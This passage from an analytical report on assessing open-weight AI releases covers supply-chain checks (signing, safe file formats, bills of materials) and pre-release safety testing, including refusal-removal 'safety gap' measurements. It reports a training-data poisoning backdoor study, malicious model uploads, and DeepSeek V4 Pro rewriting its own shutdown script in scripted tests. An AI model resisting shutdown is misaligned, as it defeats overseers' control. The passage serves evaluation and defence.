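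The results for fixing known problems were much less stable. In the April 2025 version of the paper, higher-scoring projects took about 75 days longer to replace a vulnerable component. In the August revision, which has a new title, they were 217 days faster and had 5.2 fewer vulnerabilities. This reversal makes the estimate hard to rely on.

The overall score in the April version also seems to include Scorecard's Vulnerabilities check, which marks projects down for unfixed vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams took many of their vulnerability counts from the same check, so the score and the counts would be somewhat associated even if the other practices had no effect. The analysis of individual checks avoids this problem. Oddly, it found that projects with more code review had more vulnerabilities after matching. Zahan and Williams suggest that reviewers find problems that would otherwise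 go unnoticed. They also warn that data from a single point in time can't establish whether good practice came before good results, and that well-run projects may differ in ways nobody measured, such as money or expertise.

The software evidence modestly supports using practice scores. Projects with better scores probably have fewer open vulnerabilities, but a score is a weak guide to any particular project. The number of reported flaws is also a poor measure of safety, because projects that search hardest for flaws tend to find the most.

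There are far too few open-weight developers for a study like this one. An assessor therefore can't show statistically that a practice makes models safer, and has to explain how each check would prevent or reveal harm. This is easy to do for multi-factor login, because without it a thief with a stolen password could replace the weights that everyone downloads.

### How a set of weights differs from a package

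The frameworks assume that people can read what they are checking. A programmer can open a package, follow what it does and notice a line that sends passwords to a stranger. A weights file contains billions of numbers, and no reviewer can work out from them how the model will answer a question. The Baseline's Level 1 bars "unreviewable binary artifacts" from a repository, with good reason, since the xz Utils attacker hid part of the backdoor in binary test files. On a strict reading, any repository that contains weights breaks this rule. Reviewers have to test the weights instead of reading them, but they can and should still read the smaller files that come with a model, including any code it needs to run.

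The other way to check a software file that nobody can read is to rebuild it. If a project publishes its source code and build instructions, an outsider can build the program and compare the result with the official download. The Baseline requires build instructions from Level 2. Outsiders can seldom do the same for a model, since they usually lack the training data and code and couldn't afford to repeat the training. Even with everything available, large training runs rarely produce exactly the same numbers twice, because small rounding differences build up when thousands of chips share the work. An assessor can usually check only that the model performs as the developer reported, as CAISI did when it reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results. This can expose a false performance claim but could easily miss a backdoor that only a rare phrase activates.

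Defects are also much harder to locate in a model than in ordinary software. A notice about a vulnerable package normally lists the affected versions and may identify the faulty function, so users can check their own component lists for it. A model tester can describe the prompts that cause bad behaviour and how often it happens, but usually can't identify the weights responsible. A list of the model's derivatives doesn't show which ones are affected, because fine-tuning may have removed the flaw or made it worse, so someone has to test each one. At Level 3, the Baseline asks projects to state when a vulnerability in one of their components doesn't affect them. The maker of a derivative could do the same for a flaw in the original model, but only after running the tests.

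Fixing a package can take one changed line, which a reviewer can compare with the original. Correcting a model usually means training it further, which can change its answers on subjects unrelated to the flaw. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it had intended as an improvement. A developer can sometimes publish a correction as a small add-on file, but even that can have wide effects. A model developer should therefore repeat its full set of safety tests after a fix, while a package maintainer can often test only the part that changed. Getting the fix to people who already have the model is a separate problem.

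Perhaps the most important difference is who the attacker is. Software security mostly protects users from other people, and it can rely on users to cooperate. Someone who learns that their web server has a vulnerability will normally want to fix it. But the person misusing an open-weight model may be the one running it, and they have good reason to remove its refusals and ignore any update that restores them. Some software, such as copy protection and anti-cheat systems in games, does have to resist its own users, and people regularly break it. The open-source frameworks offer little help here because open-source licences deliberately let users change the software.

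Despite these differences, the frameworks protect honest users of models well. A hospital that downloads a model has the same interests as one that installs a software package, and it benefits from most of the same checks. The frameworks do much less to protect other people from dishonest users.

### Which checks carry over

The Baseline is the easiest of the frameworks to go through item by item. Its 64 requirements fall into eight families:

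| Family | Requirements | Fit for a set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 6 | Carries over |
| Build and release | 12 | Mostly carries over, but the change log should describe changes in behaviour |
| Documentation | 8 | Mostly carries over, but build instructions would have to cover training |
| Governance | 6 | Carries over |
| Legal | 5 | Needs changing, because licences that forbid harmful uses fail |
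| Quality | 13 | Needs the most change, because reviewers can't read weights |
| Security assessment | 4 | Needs changing, because the user may be the attacker |
| Vulnerability management | 10 | Rules on reporting carry over, but automatic code scanning has no equivalent for weights |

The checks that also apply to models concern people, accounts and files, and don't depend on what the files contain. A developer can limit who may replace a release, give each version its own name, sign the files and publish an address for private security reports. These measures cost little compared with training a model, so a developer that can fund expensive training has no good excuse for leaving its upload account without multi-factor login.

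The quality requirements need the most adaptation to fit models. Software projects run automated tests before they accept a change, and the closest equivalent for a model is a set of safety and capability evaluations before each release. The match is imperfect because a software test usually passes or fails, while a model may refuse a harmful request 97 times out of 100, so someone has to decide beforehand what refusal rate is good enough. The Level 3 rule that a second person must approve each change can apply to releases instead. The reviewer would approve the test evidence, since they can't inspect the change itself. Dependency lists and bills of materials also have to cover training data and any model that the developer started from.

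The legal family of requirements could mislead an assessor. At Level 1, a licence must meet the standard definitions of open-source or free software, which don't allow restrictions on how people use the software. A developer would therefore fail if its licence forbade using the model in weapons, but would pass if it permitted every use. The requirement protects users' freedom, which is a reasonable aim for a software project, but meeting it shouldn't count as evidence of safety.

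The Baseline's levels also fit models poorly if applied as written. Levels 2 and 3 are for code projects, so a repository that holds only weights would have to meet only Level 1, however many people downloaded it. An assessor who borrows the Baseline should set the level by how widely people use the model and how capable it is.

None of the 64 requirements deals with a dangerous ability in software that works properly. At Level 2 a project must assess the security problems that could occur "within the software", and at Level 3 it must study how someone might attack the software. Neither requirement covers how a user could harm other people with the software. The SSDF states similar aims, which are to reduce vulnerabilities in released software, reduce the damage from those that remain, and prevent them from recurring.

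When GLM-5.3 turns a published Firefox fix into a working attack, the model has not malfunctioned. Defenders can use the same skill to check whether a fix works. Z.ai therefore has no bug to patch, and a perfectly secure upload would have delivered the same ability.

Software has had this problem on a smaller scale for years. Metasploit is a free toolkit of working attacks that security teams use to test their own networks, and criminals use it too. Its maintainers could meet every requirement in the Baseline without showing whether publishing the toolkit was wise. The frameworks can leave that question out because most packages do little harm when they work as intended. For a highly capable model, an assessor has to ask it separately and should record the answer in the exposure result.

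## Checking where the weights came from and whether they are unaltered

The software checks that apply best to models cover the files and the people who publish them. They establish a model's provenance, a checkable record of who produced a file, from what inputs and by what process. Most of the evidence is public, so an assessor can collect it without the developer's help.

| Check | Good evidence | What it leaves open |
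|---|---|---|
| Publisher's identity | The developer's own website links to the account that holds the files | Whether an intruder controls the account |
| Hashes and signature | One signature covers every file and matches an identity the developer has announced | Whether the signed model is safe |
| File format | The weights are in a format that can't run code, and the model needs no custom code | Whether the model itself behaves badly |
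| Bill of materials | A machine-readable list of components comes with the release | Whether the list is true |
| Base model and training data | The developer names both, with exact versions | Whether the developer left something out |
| Training record | The training system wrote and signed the record automatically | Whether the data was clean |

### Who published the files

Anyone can open a Hugging Face account with a plausible name and upload a copy of a famous model. The account that holds GLM-5.2 is called zai-org, a name a stranger could easily imitate. An assessor should therefore reach the account through the link on the developer's website.

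Account names can also change hands. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers can take over the names of some deleted or transferred Hugging Face repositories. Programs that fetch a model by name then download whatever the new owner has uploaded. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, Google's Vertex AI and thousands of open-source projects were vulnerable to this attack, though that doesn't mean anyone attacked them. Users can avoid the problem by requesting an exact version of the files rather than relying on the name alone.

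The hosting platform can also be compromised. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 obtained some of its internal data and credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models. If an intruder did replace a model's files, users could reliably detect it only if the developer had signed the originals.

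### How signing works

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so a user can confirm that a download matches the original by comparing its hash with the published one. This detects damaged files, but an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the published hash. A signature protects against this by tying the hashes to an identity that the attacker doesn't control.

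OpenSSF released a standard for signing models, called OMS, in June 2025. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, one OMS signature can cover a whole release, including the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. Developers can sign with keys they already have, but the project recommends Sigstore, a signing service that creates a temporary key each time. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process, which goes roughly like this:

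1. The signing program computes a hash of every file and puts the hashes in a list.
2. An employee, or the developer's automated training system, proves its identity to Sigstore through an existing account.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new signing key. The certificate soon expires.
4. The program signs the list with the key.
5. The program records the signature and the certificate in a public log.
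6. The developer uploads the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry alongside the weights.
7. The user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected identity. It then computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.

Temporary keys are safer because anyone who steals a permanent key can keep signing malicious files. The log helps guard against rogue employees because the company can monitor it for signatures that nobody authorised.

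A user checking a signature has to know which identity to expect, because a stranger can alter a model, sign it from their own account and get a valid signature. An assessor should check that the developer has announced its signing identity somewhere other than the download page.

The signature also has to cover everything in the release. Models come with templates, small text files that arrange a user's message before the model processes it, and people often edit these after signing. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through these unsigned files that works even when the signature on the weights is valid. Signing the whole release and checking the signature whenever the model runs prevents the attack.

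Developers can sign statements as well as files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests signing claims about how a developer made a model or how the model scored on a test. The developer can't later deny having made a signed claim, but the signature doesn't make the claim true.

### Model files that run code

Some model files can take over a computer when someone loads them. These files are usually in pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. Safetensors and GGUF are safer because they hold weights and descriptive information but no instructions to run on loading.

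Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, loaded and ran models in isolation and recorded what each one did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, or about 1 in 2,600. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when they found it. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations.

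Other counts of confirmed cases are also low. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports 23 malicious models among 77,974, or about 1 in 3,400. An earlier study that Ali and Case cite found 91 among more than 705,000. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, nearly 4% of the 1.41 million repositories the company had scanned and roughly a hundred times the rate that Ali and Case found. The rates probably differ mainly because scanners flag code that looks dangerous, while Ali and Case counted only models that did something harmful. Their method can also miss malicious code that stays inactive during the test.

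According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform scans every file each time someone changes a repository. This helps, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses for pickle files, caught only 56% of 41 malicious models, and the best of four existing scanners caught 93%.

A safe weight format doesn't remove all the risk, because some repositories have users run the publisher's own code when they load a model. Casey, Santos and colleagues (2026) study these repositories. The July intrusion at Hugging Face began in a similar way, with a malicious dataset that exploited a custom loading program and a configuration file. For full marks, a developer should publish the weights in a safe format and either require no custom code or sign the code and keep it short enough for people to review.

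### Bills of materials, base models and training data

A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program, so that users can tell whether a newly discovered vulnerability affects them. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI as well. SPDX has a model profile, which covers training, limitations, energy use and safety risks, and a dataset profile, which covers details such as how the data was collected. Links show which datasets the developer used for training and which for testing. CycloneDX lists the model as a component and attaches a model card with its architecture, datasets, test results, intended uses and known limitations.

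Neither format proves that an entry is true, as Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. A developer can omit an embarrassing dataset. Including the bill of materials in the signed release at least prevents anyone from changing it unnoticed.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested whether Hugging Face pages contain enough information to fill in an AI bill of materials. The study ran an automatic generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average score was 54 out of 100, which overstates the quality of the documentation because the tool gave every model full marks for basic fields, such as the format's version number, and nearly every model the same 40% for metadata. Together these contributed 28 points before any penalties. The average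 for the model-card fields, which matter most to a safety assessor, was under 20%. Only 211 of the models had a meaningful description.

About 39% of the models in that study named a dataset, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models across the whole platform declared training datasets. It also found that 29.6% named a base model, the existing model the developer started from. Some models have no base model because their developers trained them from scratch. When a developer names one, an assessor can test the claim by comparing samples of the two sets of weights, as *modelDNA* (2026) does.

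Large developers have also become less open about their data. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the average score on an index of AI companies' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the major gaps. A model can train on thousands of sources, so naming a few datasets shouldn't earn a developer full marks. An assessor should ask what share of the training data the developer has identified.

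### What SLSA would require of a training run

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of levels for judging how well a software producer can show how it built a package. The software requirements in the table come from SLSA's *Build* page, and the last column applies them to training.

| Level | Software requirement | Main protection | Equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
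| 0 | None | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Against mistakes | A record of the training code, settings, starting model and datasets |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build | The system that manages the training computers writes and signs the record |
| 3 | The build platform is hardened | Against tampering during the build | Training jobs can't interfere with each other or reach the signing key |

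Training does not fit well into a scheme designed for one build that produces one package. A large run can last for months, with restarts and changes of settings, and several rounds of fine-tuning usually follow. The developer would need a signed record for each stage, and the hash of the weights at the end of one stage should match the hash at the start of the next. SLSA version 1.2 also has a separate track for source code, which could cover changes to the training program.

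How much a record protects against also depends on who runs the platform. A small software project can use an outside company's build service, which has no reason to lie. A big AI developer may train on computers it controls, so even a Level 3 record would protect mostly against a rogue employee, not a dishonest company. Casper and colleagues treat proving how a developer trained a model as an open technical problem. An assessor should give credit for Level 1, which any organised developer could meet, and treat higher levels as unusually good practice.

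### How many releases are signed

Nobody seems to have counted how many prominent open-weight releases carry a signature or bill of materials from the developer. The closest figures come from *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024). Of 2.02 million changes to Hugging Face models in 2023, about 1,240 were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. These figures predate OMS and cover signatures on individual changes, which are weaker than a signature on a whole release because one model can contain both signed and unsigned changes.

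Some publishers have since begun signing their models. CoSAI reports that since March 2025 Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF describes an experiment with signed models on Google's Kaggle platform.

Experience with software packages suggests that platforms have more influence than individual developers over whether files are signed. Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no sign that major cyberattacks or new government standards had led more people to sign. Easier tools may help even without a requirement. PyPI offers Trusted Publishers, which lets an approved automated system upload a package without a stored password. The share of files uploaded this way rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025, according to PyPI (2025).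 Hugging Face could start by requiring signatures for its most popular models, but developers can sign their models without a requirement.

An assessor should verify a signature, not just note that it exists. Even on Maven Central, about a quarter of signatures in 2023 were invalid, nearly always because of problems with keys. Ordinary users rarely check signatures, and AI tools may be no better. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) found that coding assistants opened signatures and similar evidence in 16 of 2,114 trials and never verified it. Signatures will protect most people only if download tools check them automatically.

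### What provenance cannot show

The xz Utils attacker had become a co-maintainer, so the releases that contained the backdoor carried a valid signature from someone entitled to sign them. The script that activated the backdoor was in the release archives but not in the public repository, and better provenance, such as a reliable build record, could have exposed the difference. But the attacker could also have put the script in the repository and hoped that nobody would read it closely.

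Poisoned training data is harder to notice. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger one was trained on more than 20 times as much data. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a particular phrase, and the experiment did not show whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. If it does, a developer could sign every file, keep a perfect training record and still release a poisoned model, because the data was already poisoned when training began.

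Provenance is still useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find poisoned data in a public dataset, a good training record shows which models used the affected version.

Fully open releases, such as the Swiss national model, let outsiders search the training data for suspicious documents, test whether the developer removed the hazardous material it said it removed, and confirm that the published data matches the hashes in the training record. This access is most useful for checking data filtering, which outsiders can seldom verify in other releases. A search can still miss poisoned documents, since 250 of them are a tiny part of a training set and may look harmless to someone who doesn't know the trigger phrase.

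### Filling in the checklist for compressed Qwen models

Many people who run models on their own computers use compressed copies, which complicates all of these checks. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. They then tried to recreate the compressed files in four Qwen repositories that disclosed more than most. The checklist for those four looks like this:

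| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's identity | The person who compresses a model is usually not its developer | Check the publisher of the copy, not just Alibaba |
| Hashes and signature | A signature on the original weights doesn't cover a compressed file | No credit for a signature on the original |
| File format | GGUF holds weights and descriptive data | Pass |
| Bill of materials | The model card gives several inputs, but GGUF has no field for the build environment | Partial |
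| Base model and training data | The publisher's full-precision copy is available, but the training data is a matter for Alibaba | Pass for the base model |
| Record of the process | The card gives the version of the compression program, but leaves out a compiler setting and, for some models, part of the compression recipe | Partial |

Using only the information on the model cards, Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. When they supplied the missing details, they recreated seven of their eight target files exactly on a standard PC processor. An outsider who can recreate a file exactly knows that nobody altered the model during compression. The test can't detect an attacker who designs full-precision weights to turn harmful only when compressed, because compressing those weights without tampering produces the same harmful file.

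None of the 198 repositories recorded the full build environment, and only 19 gave the version of the compression program. By comparison, independent testers can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and get identical files. The Qwen publishers could close most of the gap by adding a few lines to their model cards. A developer can help by publishing and signing its own compressed versions, so users don't have to rely on a stranger's.

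## Checking what was tested before release

Provenance checks show where a model came from, but an assessor needs the developer's test results to learn what it can do. Before interpreting the scores, the assessor has to find out which version of the model the developer tested.

### One model with two failure rates

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, published an evaluation of V4 Pro, DeepSeek's flagship open-weight model. The evaluation covered hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026). Some tests gave the model a chance to interfere with the script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that V4 Pro tried to rewrite the script 40% of the time without the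 provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

Testing V4 Pro only behind those guardrails would have shown less than a third of the rate found without them. The higher rate is the relevant one for a company that runs the model on its own servers without equivalent protection. Concordia stresses that these were scripted tests, so 40% is not an estimate of how often V4 Pro resists shutdown in ordinary use. The behaviour is probably not specific to Concordia's set-up. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software, even though its safety controls were stronger than those of earlier versions.

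DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But the report states that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two sides agreed the fee in advance, whatever the outcome. DeepSeek deserves credit for accepting these terms.

The timing deserves less credit. DeepSeek released this version of V4 Pro on 13 August, and Concordia published its results on 25 November, too late to affect the release. Concordia also did black-box testing, which means studying how a model responds without examining or changing its weights, so even the 40% figure describes a model that still had all its safety training.

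### The versions that need testing

Concordia and Z.ai set out a more demanding approach in a joint framework published the same month. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer should test for the range of modified models that people could make from its weights, not only the version it uploads. Ordinary tests set a lower bound on the worst a model can do, because a dangerous answer shows that the model can produce one, but a refusal doesn't show that it can't. A tampering test gives a better idea of the upper limit. AISI likewise notes that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs can't assess the risks of modification.

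This gives an assessor at least five versions to ask about:

| Version | Who it represents |
|---|---|
| Hosted product with filters | Users of the developer's own service |
| Bare weights, unmodified | Most people who download the model |
| Weights after harmless fine-tuning or compression | Businesses and hobbyists who adapt it |
| Weights with refusals removed | Anyone who uses an "uncensored" derivative |
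| Weights with refusals removed and harmful skills added | A skilled group with money to spend |

A developer should test the last two versions even if it expects very few people to make one. Tse and colleagues accept that modifying the largest models takes expertise and a lot of computing power. But a skilled team only has to remove the safeguards once, and if it publishes the result, people with no technical skill can download it.

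Harmless fine-tuning belongs in the table because it can weaken refusals by accident. A company that adapts a model for customer service might publish a less safe version without knowing it. Testing one or two typical adaptations would let the developer warn its users.

DeepSeek's new policy, published on 3 December, covers part of the table. The company will approve hosted and open-weight releases separately, and it will test a model without its service-side filters before publishing the weights. This test would have exposed the 40% rate before release. But according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek removes only the external guardrails and leaves the model's refusal training in place. An assessor should count this as a test of the bare weights and ask separately about a tampering test.

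Test results also go out of date. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the later stages of training, the architecture, the tools a model can use or the way it is made available. A developer that has only hosted a model therefore needs new tests before publishing the weights, even though the weights are identical.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

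OpenAI carried out the first prominent worst-case test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, altered gpt-oss-120b and measured how dangerous the altered versions were in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third category that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a high level of it. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

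The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, "High" means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

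| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
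| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

The long-answer test shows why it matters which version is tested. The model OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. If OpenAI had tested only the released model, it could have published a score that looked perfect but gave readers almost no information about the knowledge in the weights.

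The alterations made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the improvement on professional challenges was within the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Open-weight models now carry out long hacking tasks far better than gpt-oss could, so developers should not cite these results as evidence that a current model is safe.

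Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might make the model more dangerous than the study suggests. They also acknowledge that they didn't alter the rival open-weight models. They therefore underestimated those models' worst-case abilities, and may have overstated how dangerous gpt-oss is by comparison.

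The tests also did not fully match OpenAI's threshold, which concerns how much a model helps novices. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous work, and the human baselines came from experts. Benchmark scores provide some evidence of how much a model helps novices, but a human uplift trial with novices would measure this more directly.

The study also reports unflattering results, which a company interested only in good publicity could have left out. For example, OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. When the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model without that reduction, it found no substantial effect on biology scores.

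### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't do

OpenAI asked outside groups to review the study before release, including METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR read an early draft, a description of the data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, then made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight and considers one of the urgent recommendations only partly addressed.

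The review improved the work. An earlier version of the laboratory protocol test had overestimated performance. METR recommended further checks on the test, and OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. METR also asked OpenAI to show how many failures were refusals and how many were due to lack of ability. Without that distinction, readers can't tell whether a low score would stay low if the refusals were removed.

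But METR's role was narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review also did not cover an organisation with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes its own weights. OpenAI also declined to show METR the internal thresholds it uses to classify a model as High, which matter more for judging the release decision than for judging the quality of the tests.

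METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. DeepSeek gave Concordia more freedom, while OpenAI involved METR at a much more useful time, and an assessor should look for both.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* complains that OpenAI decided on the release without external oversight. This is a little harsh, since METR reviewed the methods and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio helped run the outside biology tests. But neither could stop the release, so the complaint is fair if oversight means some power over the outcome.

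### Few developers have followed

OpenAI hoped the study would guide other developers. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, according to Transformer.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in a broader review for the research organisation RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They argue that existing tests largely suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They propose four evaluation approaches in proportion to those risks, and compare them with how developers tested 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

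"Most" of 37 is at least 19, so no more than 17 families can have satisfied some but not all of the four. An index that gave credit only for satisfying all four would treat those families the same as the ones that satisfied none. Partial credit is more useful here, as long as the assessor reports which parts are missing.

Z.ai did more with GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Vetted security partners tested the model during the delay, and Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

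This is an improvement on releasing first and testing later, but two weeks is a short time to test a model of that size, correct any serious problem and test again. An assessor should ask whether the partners could examine and modify the weights or only send requests to the model, and whether Z.ai changed anything because of what they found. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, but three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, so their account isn't independent evidence.

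### Measuring the safety gap

The gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them can be given as a number. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software for doing this. They work at the safety research group FAR.AI. The toolkit tests a model before and after removing its safeguards and combines two measurements each time:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

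safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that would help with dangerous work, but they are harmless in themselves, so models seldom refuse them. The compliance rate is the share of 1,111 openly harmful requests that the model complies with, as judged by another AI model.

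The main experiment used five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests. With their safeguards removed, the models complied with as many as 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions hardly changed, so their refusals had concealed knowledge they already had. Accuracy increased with model size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest.

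A simplified calculation with these figures shows why model size matters. Suppose the smallest and largest models both comply with 5% of harmful requests before the removal and 95% after.

| Model | Accuracy | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Largest | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The two models look almost equally safe with safeguards, but the larger one is much more capable without them. Tests of the released version would miss nearly all of this difference, and they would miss more as models grew. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, though they caution that two families aren't enough to establish a general rule.

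The number is only a rough guide. Multiplying the two measurements assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful requests as on harmless multiple-choice questions, which may not be true. Guessing also inflates the result, because each question has four possible answers and a model that knew nothing but always complied would score about 0.25. Some of the altered models also scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on ordinary trivia questions, a drop that didn't show up in their multiple-choice scores. A clumsy tampering test can therefore produce a less capable model than a careful attacker would. The assessor should check that the developer's altered model still performs well on ordinary tasks.

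Model size is also a practical problem. With eight high-end chips, the toolkit can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters, but GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion. Casper and colleagues identify the computing power needed for tampering tests as an obstacle to evaluating many models. A developer that has just trained a very large model already has the necessary equipment, so it has less excuse than an outside assessor for skipping these tests.

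### When a small gap is bad news

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web, it found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark on it.

On these tasks, GLM-5.2 would have almost no safety gap, since there were no refusals to remove. A small gap can therefore mean that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it has the knowledge and provides it without refusing. Assessors need to see the model's scores both with and without its safeguards. The best result is low dangerous capability in both versions.

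GLM 5.1, the previous version, had the top AIR-Bench score for refusals. The two results come from different models and different tests, so they don't contradict each other. But a developer can train a model to refuse many kinds of obviously bad requests while leaving it willing to help with technical work that could do more damage.

A developer may also have intended its model never to refuse hacking tasks. Security teams need help with many of the same tasks, and Claude's refusals would frustrate them. If Z.ai intended this, it should have explained why the benefit to defenders justified the choice. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer questions from TechCrunch, which first reported SaferAI's results.

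Claude's refusals also complicated the comparison, because when a model won't attempt a test, its score doesn't measure its ability. OpenAI avoided this in its biology study by using a version of o3 without refusals, but outsiders can't normally get such a version of a closed model. They should record a refused test as a missing result, not a low score.

### Outside testers and the weights

Once a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can test them without permission. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests the security company ran on its own copy, including open-ended searches for vulnerabilities in real targets. The model solved three tasks that required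 several steps and a new approach after a first attempt failed.

These tests help anyone deciding whether to use GLM-5.2, but they aren't evidence that Z.ai behaved carefully. An assessor should credit them to the testers. An independent test after release belongs in the exposure result, and should raise the practice result only if the developer arranged it or acted on it.

| Model | Outside testing | Timing | Access |
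|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | METR reviewed the methods | Before release | Draft paper, data description and transcripts |
| GLM-5.3 | Security partners tested hacking ability | Before the weights came out | Controlled access to the model |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI assessed capability and safeguards | Finished 22 days after release | Downloaded weights |
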